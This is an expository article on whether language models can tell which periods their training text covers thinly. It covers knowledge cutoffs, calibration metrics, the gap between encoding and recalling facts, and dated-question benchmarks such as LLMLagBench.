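# Do Language Models Know Which Periods They Know Little About?

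## What it means to know where one's knowledge is thin

Large language models learn from text that covers some periods far better than others. The 1990s left newspapers, books and decades of later commentary, while some medieval kingdoms left little more than inscriptions and travellers' reports. Coverage is also poor for the last months before the training text ends, because most of what people will write about those months does not exist yet. *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, a short tutorial from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a model's knowledge as often being "thin on anything rare, recent, or niche".

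Temporal density is the amount of training text relevant to a given period, regardless of when that text was written. A thin period has low temporal density, whether it is recent or long past. A model that knew where its knowledge was thin would be less confident about such periods to the extent that its answers about them were worse.

Suppose a model has no access to search and its training text ends in June 2026. It should be close to certain that France won the men's football World Cup in 1998, because so many documents mention it. It should be much less confident about who won a small town's mayoral election in the third week of June 2026, unless it actually recalls the result, because a few local news reports may cover the election and the model may not have seen one. It should have very little confidence in any name it gives for the ruler of Alodia, a medieval Nubian kingdom in what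 is now Sudan, in the year 1050, because historians know only a handful of Alodia's kings by name. But it could be quite confident that the surviving sources probably don't settle who ruled that year.

A model should be less confident about a period when its answers are less accurate, not merely because its knowledge of the period is thin. If a large earthquake struck in June 2026, thousands of reports could appear within days, and a model that learned the facts from them would be right to state them firmly, even if it knew little else about that month.

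### Training and the three kinds of cutoff

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, and it acquires most of its factual knowledge this way. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant and shapes how it answers, hedges and refuses. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 in these terms. The company also filters its training text and removes duplicates, which could change how much text about a period remains.

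*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reports that pretrained models have reasonably trustworthy confidence on multiple-choice tasks, and that post-training makes it worse even where it raises accuracy. One explanation the paper cites is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores reward guessing. A pretrained model might therefore have a usable signal of which periods it knows little about, but the finished assistant no longer expresses it.

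Three dates can mark where a model's knowledge ends. The reported cutoff is the date the developer gives for the end of the training data. The reliable cutoff is the date up to which the developer says the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The effective cutoff is the date at which the model's knowledge of a given source or subject ends, as measured by tests. Researchers have found that the effective cutoff can differ from the reported one.

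Anthropic published two dates for the knowledge of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. It trained the model on public information through July 2025 but called its knowledge most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. Anthropic thus considered the model's knowledge less extensive and reliable for the last six months covered by its training data. The gap was one month for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 and two for Claude Opus 4. *Claude Opus 4.6* lists a reliable cutoff of May 2025 and training data through August 2025, a three-month gap, for the model Anthropic released in February 2026.

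Since then the two dates have been the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Sonnet 5* give January 2026 for both, *Claude Opus 5* gives May 2026, and *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a reliable cutoff of June 2026 for the four current models (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5).

Coverage may still be uneven near the end of the training data. Anthropic's definition of the reliable cutoff includes no test or threshold, so the change could come from fresher data, better training on that data, or a different way of picking the date. Training data that ends in June 2026 also contains nothing that people wrote about that month in July or later. Users may not see the distinction between the reliable cutoff and the end of the training data, because Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives only one date per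 model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that date is July 2025, five months after the reliable cutoff.

### Three reasons for not knowing

A wrong answer about a thin period can have three causes. People may have recorded little, as with Alodia's kings. A record may exist, in a local newspaper or an undigitised archive, but be missing from the developer's training text. Or the model may have learned the fact but fail to recall it when asked.

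Language models often fail to recall facts they have encoded. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, and counted the fact as encoded if the model usually supplied it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed after the passage. Then they removed the passage and asked about the same fact in four ways, two of them in reverse. (A model may know that Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which band played its first show there.) A model had to get all four right to count as knowing the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not directly recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. When the models could reason before answering, the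 share fell to 11–12%.

Recall failed most often for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% in the rare group and 84.6% in the popular one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) also suggests that models encode some facts they fail to recall. Giving a model only the first token of the correct answer fixed between a fifth and a half of its errors on English questions with multi-token answers, while random or incorrect openings did not help. Some of those corrections may be lucky guesses, since the first token gives away part of the answer, but the models also often recognised the completed answer as correct.

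Neither result is about periods. Calderon and colleagues measured rarity by page views, and everything in their test comes from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training. A high encoding rate there is weak evidence that a model has encoded last month's local elections. Still, the work suggests that a model may well have read the relevant text even when it fails on an obscure period.

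The remedy for thin knowledge depends on its cause. Searching can supply a record that the training text lacked. More reasoning can help a model recall a fact it failed to retrieve. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not directly know. Neither remedy will identify a king whom no surviving source names. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use a standard division between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the question and cannot be reduced by more data, and epistemic uncertainty, which more training data or better search could reduce. The Alodia question fits neither category well, since its wording is clear and more training text may not help.

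### Reading a model's confidence

Confidence here means a model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers cannot observe this estimate directly, so they infer it from one of several signals.

Token probabilities come from the model's own calculation. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product over its $T$ tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$:

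$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\cdot P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives longer answers smaller products, so researchers often take the $T$-th root to compare answers of different lengths. A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Researchers can also measure agreement between samples by asking the same question many times and counting how often the most common answer appears. This requires neither a stated percentage nor access to the probabilities. Refusals and hedges are a cruder signal, but they are what most users see.

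These signals can give different results for the same model. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It measured confidence both by the percentage a model stated and by how often the model repeated an answer when asked the same question 100 times. The models consistently stated percentages higher than their accuracy, but for one of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, the frequency of the most common answer roughly matched its accuracy. GPT-4o declined to answer only 1% of the questions, though it got 38% right. SimpleQA is of little help on recent events because every question had to be answerable as of the end of 2023.

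Agreement is limited too, because its precision depends on the number of samples, as *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. With five samples, it moves in steps of 20 percentage points, too coarse to show a modest drop on any single question. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reads token scores in three prompt contexts and counts how often the choice of context changes whether the token score or the stated percentage performs better. Comparisons between periods therefore need to keep the signal and the prompt fixed, or a change of wording could be mistaken for a change in self-knowledge.

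### Scoring confidence against accuracy

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

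$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Discrimination is a separate property, namely how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer $x^+$ has a higher confidence score $\hat s$ than a randomly chosen wrong answer $x^-$:

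$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(\hat s(x^+) > \hat s(x^-)\bigr)$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer carries more confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Chance gives 0.5, and ties conventionally count as half a win. *CALIBER* (2026) notes that confidence can be well calibrated on average and still fail to distinguish successes from failures.

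### Two periods, one average

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about the 1990s and 100 about the last three months before its cutoff. It gets 80% of the 1990s questions right and gives each answer 70% confidence. It gets 40% of the recent questions right and gives each answer 50% confidence. Over all 200 questions, its accuracy and average confidence are both 60%, so the average gap is zero. But its confidence is 10 points too low for the 1990s and 10 points too high for the recent months, where a user most needs to be warned that an answer may be wrong.

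The standard scores partly measure this. The table compares the model with two hypothetical models that have the same accuracy in each period.

| Model | Confidence, 1990s | Confidence, last three months | Average gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the example | 70% | 50% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Same confidence everywhere | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
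| Confidence equal to accuracy in each period | 80% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

ECE gives a perfect score to the model that makes no distinction between the periods, since all its answers land in one bin and 60% of them are right. It gives a worse score to the model in the example, which at least lowers its confidence for recent events. AUROC looks only at the ranking, so it cannot tell the example from the ideal. The Brier score does put the three in the right order, but by small margins, and it doesn't reveal which period is at fault. For that one has to compute the gap separately for each period $t$:

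$$\mathrm{gap}(t) = \mathrm{conf}(t) - \mathrm{acc}(t)$$

This is the simplest form of calibration by period. The test of self-knowledge is whether confidence falls with accuracy from period to period, and by how much. In the example, accuracy falls by 40 points and confidence by 20, so confidence drops only half as much as it should.

A hundred questions is a small sample for a real version of this test. At 40% accuracy the standard error is about 5 points, and the 10-point gap in the example is only about twice that. Question difficulty also varies, and front-page questions about last month may be easier than trivia about 1994, so a fall in accuracy need not come from thin training text. A researcher can check whether confidence tracks accuracy without knowing why accuracy fell, but needs further evidence to attribute the fall to temporal density.

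Developers seldom publish even pooled calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases or families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Knowing the date is not enough

A model can state its cutoff date correctly by repeating a date it was given, without knowing which periods it knows little about. Anthropic gives Claude the date in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the reliable cutoff as "the end of Jun 2026". Without such help, models often get their own cutoff wrong. A model could also be unable to name its cutoff but still be appropriately less confident about the final months before it.

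In the same prompt, Anthropic instructs Claude to note that its information on current events may be outdated and to suggest a web search. This stock warning is sensible advice for users, but a model could give it without knowing where its knowledge is thin. If the model attached the warning to every question about recent news, the warning would accompany right and wrong answers alike, and it would never appear on a question about Alodia.

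An older instruction requires something closer to self-knowledge. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2026) tells the model to warn of possible hallucination when an answer contains precise details "unlikely to be found more than once or twice on the internet", and to leave the warning out when the information probably appears there many times. The model can't determine which case applies from a date in the prompt, so it has to judge for itself how much text there was on the subject.

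## How training text is spread over time, and what that does to recall

Temporal density depends on the period a document discusses, regardless of when it was written. A document may discuss a much earlier period, but it can't report events that happened after it was written. Researchers usually work with dates that are easier to get, such as when an editor saved a version of a page or when a web crawler (a program that downloads pages in bulk) collected it. These dates can be far from the period discussed. For example, a crawler might have collected a 1910 newspaper article about the Crimean War of the 1850s from a library's website in 2023.

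### Finding a cutoff from old versions of Wikipedia

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced a way to find a model's effective cutoff for a particular source without access to its training text. They dated text by version, not by the period it discusses. Their measure is perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ it is

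$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A model that gave every token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Text that closely resembles something in the training data usually has a low perplexity.

Wikipedia suits the method because its editors keep rewriting the same pages. The article on Liverpool from 2017 differs in wording from the article of 2020, and a model that learned from the 2020 version should predict that version best. The procedure has four steps:

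1. Take 5,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia pages and download a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest.
4. Rescale the monthly averages to run from 0 to 1. The month with the lowest value is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

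The lowest month marks the version the model fits best, which may be older than the newest version it learned from. The low point is often broad, so Cheng and colleagues advise reading it as a range of dates.

They tried the method on models whose training data is public or well described. Three, including Pythia, learned from the Pile, a public dataset that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. As expected, their perplexity dropped sharply around that month. RedPajama's training data includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest around mid-2019. Other websites had copied Wikipedia's pages, so one of the Falcon models had a low point around January 2020 even though its developers had excluded wikipedia.org.

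The team also tested New York Times articles, dated by publication. Perplexity rose in early 2020 for models whose web text ended that year. The method can therefore find when coverage ends for a source that grows by adding new articles, but for a source that people keep revising and copying, it finds the version most common in the training text.

### Why the copies are old

To explain RedPajama's result, Cheng and colleagues searched its training data for documents that nearly matched one of their Wikipedia versions, and assigned each document to the month whose version it matched best. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents came from versions older than 2023. Perplexity was lowest around the dates most of the documents came from.

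One cause is that new web crawls contain old pages. Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A Common Crawl collection from 2023 contains many versions of Wikipedia pages dating back to 2016. The RedPajama dataset combined five such collections from 2019 to 2023, which further increased the share of old versions.

The other cause is that the software developers use to delete repeated documents often misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. RedPajama even kept some exact duplicates. If many copies of an old version of a page survive, they can outweigh the single up-to-date one.

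Removing duplicates can also make the effective cutoff earlier when the software works as intended. The Pile's developers deliberately included three copies of their March 2020 version of Wikipedia. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp low point was gone and the effective cutoff was earlier. This is their best evidence about causes, because the models compared belong to the same family and were trained on the same underlying data.

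The mismatch persists in newer models. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, applied Cheng and colleagues' method to five models whose training data ended in December 2023. Perplexity was lowest on text from September or October 2018 for two OLMo 2 models, and from between May 2019 and November 2020 for three Llama 3 models. The paper treats the distance from the end of the training data as an error, which averaged 2.71 years over 13 models, compared with about ten months for its own estimate from verb tense. But Cheng and colleagues weren't trying to recover the reported cutoff. The perplexity and verb-tense results are compatible if the models learned a good deal from recent text but were trained on many more copies of old Wikipedia pages.

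Other definitions of the effective cutoff would give other dates. *FinCutBench* (2026) describes one by Jia (2026), which takes the last month for which a model's tendency to recall exceeds a threshold. A model like RedPajama could still exceed that threshold for months well after 2019. In the Allen Institute for AI's article *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marone explains that the team also ran the method on some closed models but couldn't verify the findings without the training data.

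### Which years the text mentions

Counting the years a corpus mentions comes closer to measuring temporal density. Van Adrichem and colleagues did this for OLMo 2, whose training data Ai2 publishes. They counted phrases of the form "In [year]" for every year from 1900 to 2100, because a bare four-digit number may not be a year. OLMo 2 is pretrained first on a large general web corpus and then on a smaller, more carefully selected mix. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second, although the data run to 2023. In the post-training data, it was 2023.

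These peaks suggest that the training data contains less text about the last years before the cutoff than about the years around 2010, but the measure probably exaggerates the difference. A reporter in June 2022 tends to write "on Tuesday" where a later historian would write "in 2022", so the count misses much of the text that people produce while events are happening. It also doesn't cover years before 1900.

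Counting the years in a model's answers gives a different result. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) prompted GPT-4o-mini to list facts about very many subjects. Among facts that included a year, later years were steadily more common until the count fell from 549 for 2023 to 75 for 2024, consistent with the model's stated cutoff. These counts measure what one model recalls, and OpenAI hasn't published its training text. Still, the model produced more facts for 2023, its last well-covered year, than for 2010. Yearly totals are too coarse to show a drop in the last few months before the cutoff.

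Fewer studies have counted how much training text covers the older past. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies what models know poorly. Its "Forgotten Past" category covers history with little presence online today. According to the paper, this problem is worst for regions whose records were digitised late or unevenly. Alodia would be an extreme case. The "New Tail" category covers events after the training cutoff, so neither category includes the months just before the cutoff, which have little training text.

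### How the text itself changes

A corpus can contain plenty of text from every year and still represent recent writing poorly, because the web changes. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured this in three large pretraining corpora built from Common Crawl: FineWeb-Edu (2013–2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013–2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013–2024). They grouped documents by the year they were crawled, not the year they were written or the period they discuss.

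All three corpora drifted in similar ways. Documents became longer and easier to compress. The mix of topics and parts of speech moved further from where it started in 2013 almost every year. So did the average meaning of the documents, as measured by models that turn text into vectors. A single corpus could change over time as much as two of the corpora differed from each other.

Some of the drift comes from changes in the crawler. The sharpest came in 2017, when Common Crawl began collecting pages from a much wider range of sites. The number of distinct hosts doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two corpora. Text that a detector classed as AI-generated also rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but the other trends had begun long before.

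The team then trained a separate small model, with 411 million parameters, on each year's text and tested it on every other year. If $L(s,t)$ is the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on text from year $t$ for a model trained on year $s$, the cost of the mismatch is

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

Subtracting $L(t,t)$ removes the effect of some years' text being harder to predict than others'. The remaining loss grew smoothly with the gap between training and test years, and it was higher for models trained on the past and tested on the future than for the reverse. Since every crawl also contains old pages, grouping text by the year it was written might show a steeper rise.

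This is weak evidence about factual knowledge, because a model can predict the style of 2025 badly and still know what happened that year. But it gives developers a reason to favour recent text. In a further experiment, models trained only on the latest five years of text usually predicted the next year's general web text and biomedical papers better than models trained on everything, though scientific preprints showed no clear advantage. Thomas and colleagues suggest sampling older text less often while keeping some of it. If developers do this, their training data will cover the recent past more and older periods less, at least those whose only good accounts are old.

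### Does text about an event keep accumulating?

The usual explanation for why training data contains little text about its final months is that people keep writing about events for years after they happen. Reports come first, followed by court cases, memoirs, anniversaries and passing mentions in articles about other subjects.

This can be put as a sum. Let $m(t,w)$ be the amount of text about period $t$ that people write in period $w$. The density of period $t$, in a corpus that ends at $c$, is then

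$$D(t,c) = \sum_{w=t}^{c} m(t,w)$$

If most of the text about a month appears within a few weeks, only the last few weeks before the cutoff will be thinly covered, but if it keeps appearing for a decade, the whole decade before the cutoff will have less coverage than it will eventually have. This ignores the small amount that people write about a period in advance.

*Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that models do worse on the latest events because people update the web only gradually, so new information may not yet be common enough in the training data. The OLMo 2 year counts fit this hypothesis, since mentions peak 13 to 15 years before the data end. But those counts combine text from all years of writing, so they can't show whether the peak comes from slow accumulation or from the many old documents a corpus may contain, which seldom mention years after they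 were written.

Repeated crawling would produce the same pattern even if nobody wrote anything more. An article from January 2020 can turn up in every later crawl, while one from the month before the cutoff can turn up in only one or two. Removing every duplicate would cancel this effect, but Cheng and colleagues found that deduplication is far from perfect.

Evidence from Wikipedia suggests a short delay. *How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?* (2017) compared Wikipedia's revision history with New York Times articles from 2001 to 2007. Only 12% of the people, places and other entities mentioned on event pages got their own page after the event page appeared. *Approaches for Enriching and Improving Textual Knowledge Bases* (2018) reports that most event pages appeared soon after the first news article, and that in recent years about 13% of entities got their own page after the event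 page. However, both works record when a page first appears. The page, and what people write about its subject elsewhere, may keep growing for years.

Accumulation is therefore a plausible conjecture. A direct test would need a corpus with reliable writing dates, so that one could count the mentions of, say, March 2015 in documents from each later month. How long mentions keep accumulating probably differs by subject. Historians will still be writing about a war fifty years later, but coverage of a small town's mayoral election may be nearly complete within two weeks.

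### From less text to worse recall

Whatever the reason a period has little training text, models generally recall less about subjects with less text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) could measure this directly in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* because they had OLMo-7B's training data. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents that contained both the subject and the answer (France and Paris, for instance). The logarithm of that count correlated with the probability of correct recall at $r = 0.93$.

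Frequency is a much weaker predictor of whether the model recalls a single fact. In English, the best rule was to predict correct recall whenever at least 108 documents contained the pair. It was right for 82% of the facts, but the model answered roughly 80% of the English questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have done almost as well. Nearly all the rule's mistakes were on about 200 facts that met the threshold but that the model still got wrong.

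Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency with model size in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from education in general to preventing school dropout in rural areas. This produced over 8,900 references. An automated service checked the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of each one, and another model judged its relevance, which together gave a quality score between 0 and 1. (Smith co-founded the checking service, but the other authors tested it against human ratings. It agreed with 94.4% of them and never passed a fabricated reference as real.)

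They fitted the formula to 16 models with known sizes, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and 3,661 of the references:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, and the coefficients only make sense if it is in billions. $S$ is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications, and stands in for the unknown amount of training text on the topic. $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The estimates were $\alpha = 1.48$, $\beta = 0.46$ and $\gamma = -5.19$. The formula explained 60% of the variance in quality. Model size alone accounted for 42%, and topic frequency added 18 percentage points.

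The formula is based on the idea that a network stores more facts than it has separate dimensions for, so the facts interfere with one another. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger network has less interference. In line with this, larger models could recall papers with fewer citations. The references that Llama 3.1 8B got right had a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for the 405B model.

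Suppose, purely for illustration, that the same coefficients applied to facts about a period, with $S$ as the number of documents about it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10,000 documents would have

$$z = 1.48 \times 2 + 0.46 \times 4 - 5.19 = -0.39, \qquad \sigma(z) \approx 0.40$$

The same calculation gives these illustrative scores:

| Documents about the period | 10 billion parameters | 100 billion | 400 billion |
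|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

If only a tenth of the 10,000 documents existed when the training data ended, the 100-billion-parameter model's score would fall from 0.40 to 0.30. Doubling the model's size would make up for the loss. Under these coefficients, a tenfold cut in text never lowers the score by more than about 11 points, and a drop that size is hard to detect in a small test. With 100 questions per period, the standard error of the difference between two such periods would be almost 7 points.

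The real effect on dated facts could be larger or smaller. Each model chose which references to list, so on a broad topic it could pick famous papers. It has no such choice when asked about a particular week. $S$ also combines how often the literature repeats a fact with how many different facts there are. Ten thousand reports of one earthquake should teach a model that earthquake very well, but ten thousand reports that each cover a different council meeting may teach it little about any of them. Since no one varied the amount of text while holding the rest of training fixed, the fit can't establish that frequency causes better recall.

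### Stored but not recalled

A missing reference in Smith and colleagues' test could mean that the model never learned the paper or that it couldn't recall it. Calderon and colleagues separated these possibilities and found that the strongest models store nearly as many rare facts as popular ones but recall far fewer of the rare ones. Storage is still a large problem in smaller models. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to store 85% of the facts, and the largest, with 27 billion, failed to store 23%. As storage improved across the family, a growing share of the errors came from facts the models had stored but couldn't recall. Such facts accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors.

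If periods behave like rare subjects, small models will often get questions about periods with little training text wrong because they haven't stored the facts, while frontier models will more often have stored the facts but fail to recall them. Reasoning before answering should then help frontier models most on those periods. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. It helped much less with facts that models hadn't stored, recovering at most about a fifth of them.

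Reasoning may not help with every kind of fact or in every model. In the test of scholarly references, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.17 with reasoning and 0.23 without it, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.21 with reasoning and 0.29 without it.

Models in that test seldom refused to answer, even when their recall was poor. The checking service could verify only 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 1B gave. On political science, that model listed Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* eight times under different years, and only one other work. Across all 912 combinations of model and topic, the only refusal came from GPT-5 Nano, on biometric voter registration. The prompt had demanded ten references and forbidden commentary, which left models little room to express uncertainty.

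## Tests with dated questions around the training cutoff

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, gave models more opportunity to say they didn't know than Smith and colleagues had. They asked 35 models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, and told them not to speculate and to write "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. Since every question has a date, the results show how accuracy and refusals change as events approach and pass a model's cutoff.

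### How the benchmark finds a cutoff

The researchers sampled about 80,000 news items and grouped each day's items by topic. The language model DeepSeek-V3 drafted about 8,400 questions from stories covered by an average of ten outlets. The researchers then kept only the questions whose answers nobody could have worked out before the event. For example, they kept a question about who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024 but dropped one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. This left about seven questions per week.

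DeepSeek-V3 also graded the answers. An answer scored 2 if it fully matched the reference answer, 1 if it partly matched and 0 if it did not match at all. On a sample of 500 questions, the grades agreed well with those of two human graders (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 and 0.83).

To find where a model's knowledge ends, the team used an algorithm called PELT, which cuts a time-ordered series into segments with different averages. Suppose it cuts the scores $s_i$ at $k$ points into segments $S_1, \ldots, S_{k+1}$ with averages $\bar s_j$. In its usual form for this task, PELT chooses the cuts that minimise

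$$\sum_{j=1}^{k+1}\sum_{i \in S_j}(s_i - \bar s_j)^2 + \beta k$$

The penalty $\beta$ stops the algorithm from adding a cut, or changepoint, for every random dip. A model can have several changepoints, so the method can find a partial loss of knowledge well before the final one.

### Refusals and the answers that remain

Claude Sonnet 4 has two changepoints, in February 2023 and December 2024. Its average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 and then to 0.05, while its refusal rate rose from 28.7% to 46.8% and then to 95.1%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has one changepoint, in September 2023. Its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19, but its refusal rate rose only from 5.9% to 32.2%.

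These averages mix refusals with wrong answers. What matters for self-knowledge is how good the answers are when the model chooses to give one. Pęzik and colleagues don't calculate this, but it follows from their figures if a refusal scores zero. With an average score $\bar s$ and a refusal rate $r$, the average score of attempted answers is

$$\bar s_{\text{attempted}} = \frac{\bar s}{1 - r}$$

The paper never states this assumption, but it is reasonable because "I don't know" has no overlap with a reference answer, and the paper's discussion of limitations treats frequent refusals as a cause of low scores. However, the refusal count also includes evasive answers, a few of which might have earned a point.

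| Model | Events | Average score | Refusals | Average score of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | after December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | to September 2023 | 0.72 | 5.9% | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | after September 2023 | 0.19 | 32.2% | 0.28 |
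| Gemma 3 4B | to January 2024 | 0.36 | 0.4% | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | after January 2024 | 0.14 | 12.6% | 0.16 |

Sonnet 4's attempted answers were as good for 2023 and 2024 as for the two years before, although its overall score was a quarter lower. Its refusals seem to have risen in step with the number of questions it couldn't answer. The figure of 1.0 for the last segment is weak evidence because Sonnet 4 attempted only about 15 of the roughly 300 questions, so a few lucky guesses or grading errors could change the average a lot.

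GPT-OSS-120B did much worse. To keep the average score of its attempted answers at 0.77 after September 2023, it would have had to refuse about 75% of the questions, more than twice as many as it did. The answers it gave instead of refusing were close to guesses. For comparison, a further-trained version of Mistral Small 3.2 averaged about 0.27 on 252 questions that Pęzik and colleagues looked at about events after its cutoff. The original Mistral Small refused nearly all questions about 2025 and got the 15 it attempted wrong. GPT-OSS-120B also seldom refused questions about events before September 2023, where its answers were already poor, so its problem isn't limited to recent events.

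Grok-4, from xAI, was accurate for longer. Until November 2024 it averaged 1.67, or 1.79 excluding the 6.5% of questions it refused. After a second changepoint on 1 January 2025, it refused 77% of the questions. The rise was large and well timed, but Grok-4 still attempted nearly a quarter of the questions about events it had probably never read about. Among the models with a changepoint, refusal rates after the last one ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt encouraged refusals, so all these rates could be lower in ordinary use.

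A steady score on attempted answers doesn't prove that a model refuses the questions it would answer poorly. If Sonnet 4 had known as much about 2024 as about 2023 but had declined a larger random share of the 2024 questions because they were more recent, its score on attempted answers would also have stayed at 1.75. Making the model answer the questions it had refused would show whether it does worse on them.

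Results from other models suggest that the ignorance was real. Eleven of the 35 models, from nine developers, have their first changepoint in the second half of February 2023. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, refused only 14% of all questions, and its score fell from 1.11 to 0.88 at that point. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4's early changepoint marks the end of one phase of training, followed by later updates on less data. But nine developers are unlikely to have all ended a phase in the same fortnight. It seems more likely that the questions became harder from about then, or that a source of text shared by many developers covered later events less well. Neither Grok model has a changepoint there, which is some evidence against the first explanation. If the shared source is the reason, the period with little training text began almost two years before Sonnet 4's cutoff.

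The benchmark has too few questions to reveal much about the last month or two before a cutoff. It has seven per week, or about 30 per month, so a monthly refusal rate near 47% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and only a large change would be detectable.

### What models say about their own cutoff

Pęzik and colleagues also asked the models when their training data ended. Most of the answers that missed were too early, some by years.

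| Model | Developer's date | Last changepoint before the final collapse in scores | Date the model gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 | late 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | mid-2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | December 2024 | April 2024 |
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | August 2023 | 2021 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

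The cutoff Grok-4 gave was off by about a year, and the one GPT-OSS-120B gave was two years earlier than even its measured cutoff. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, instead gave April 2025, three months later than its last changepoint.

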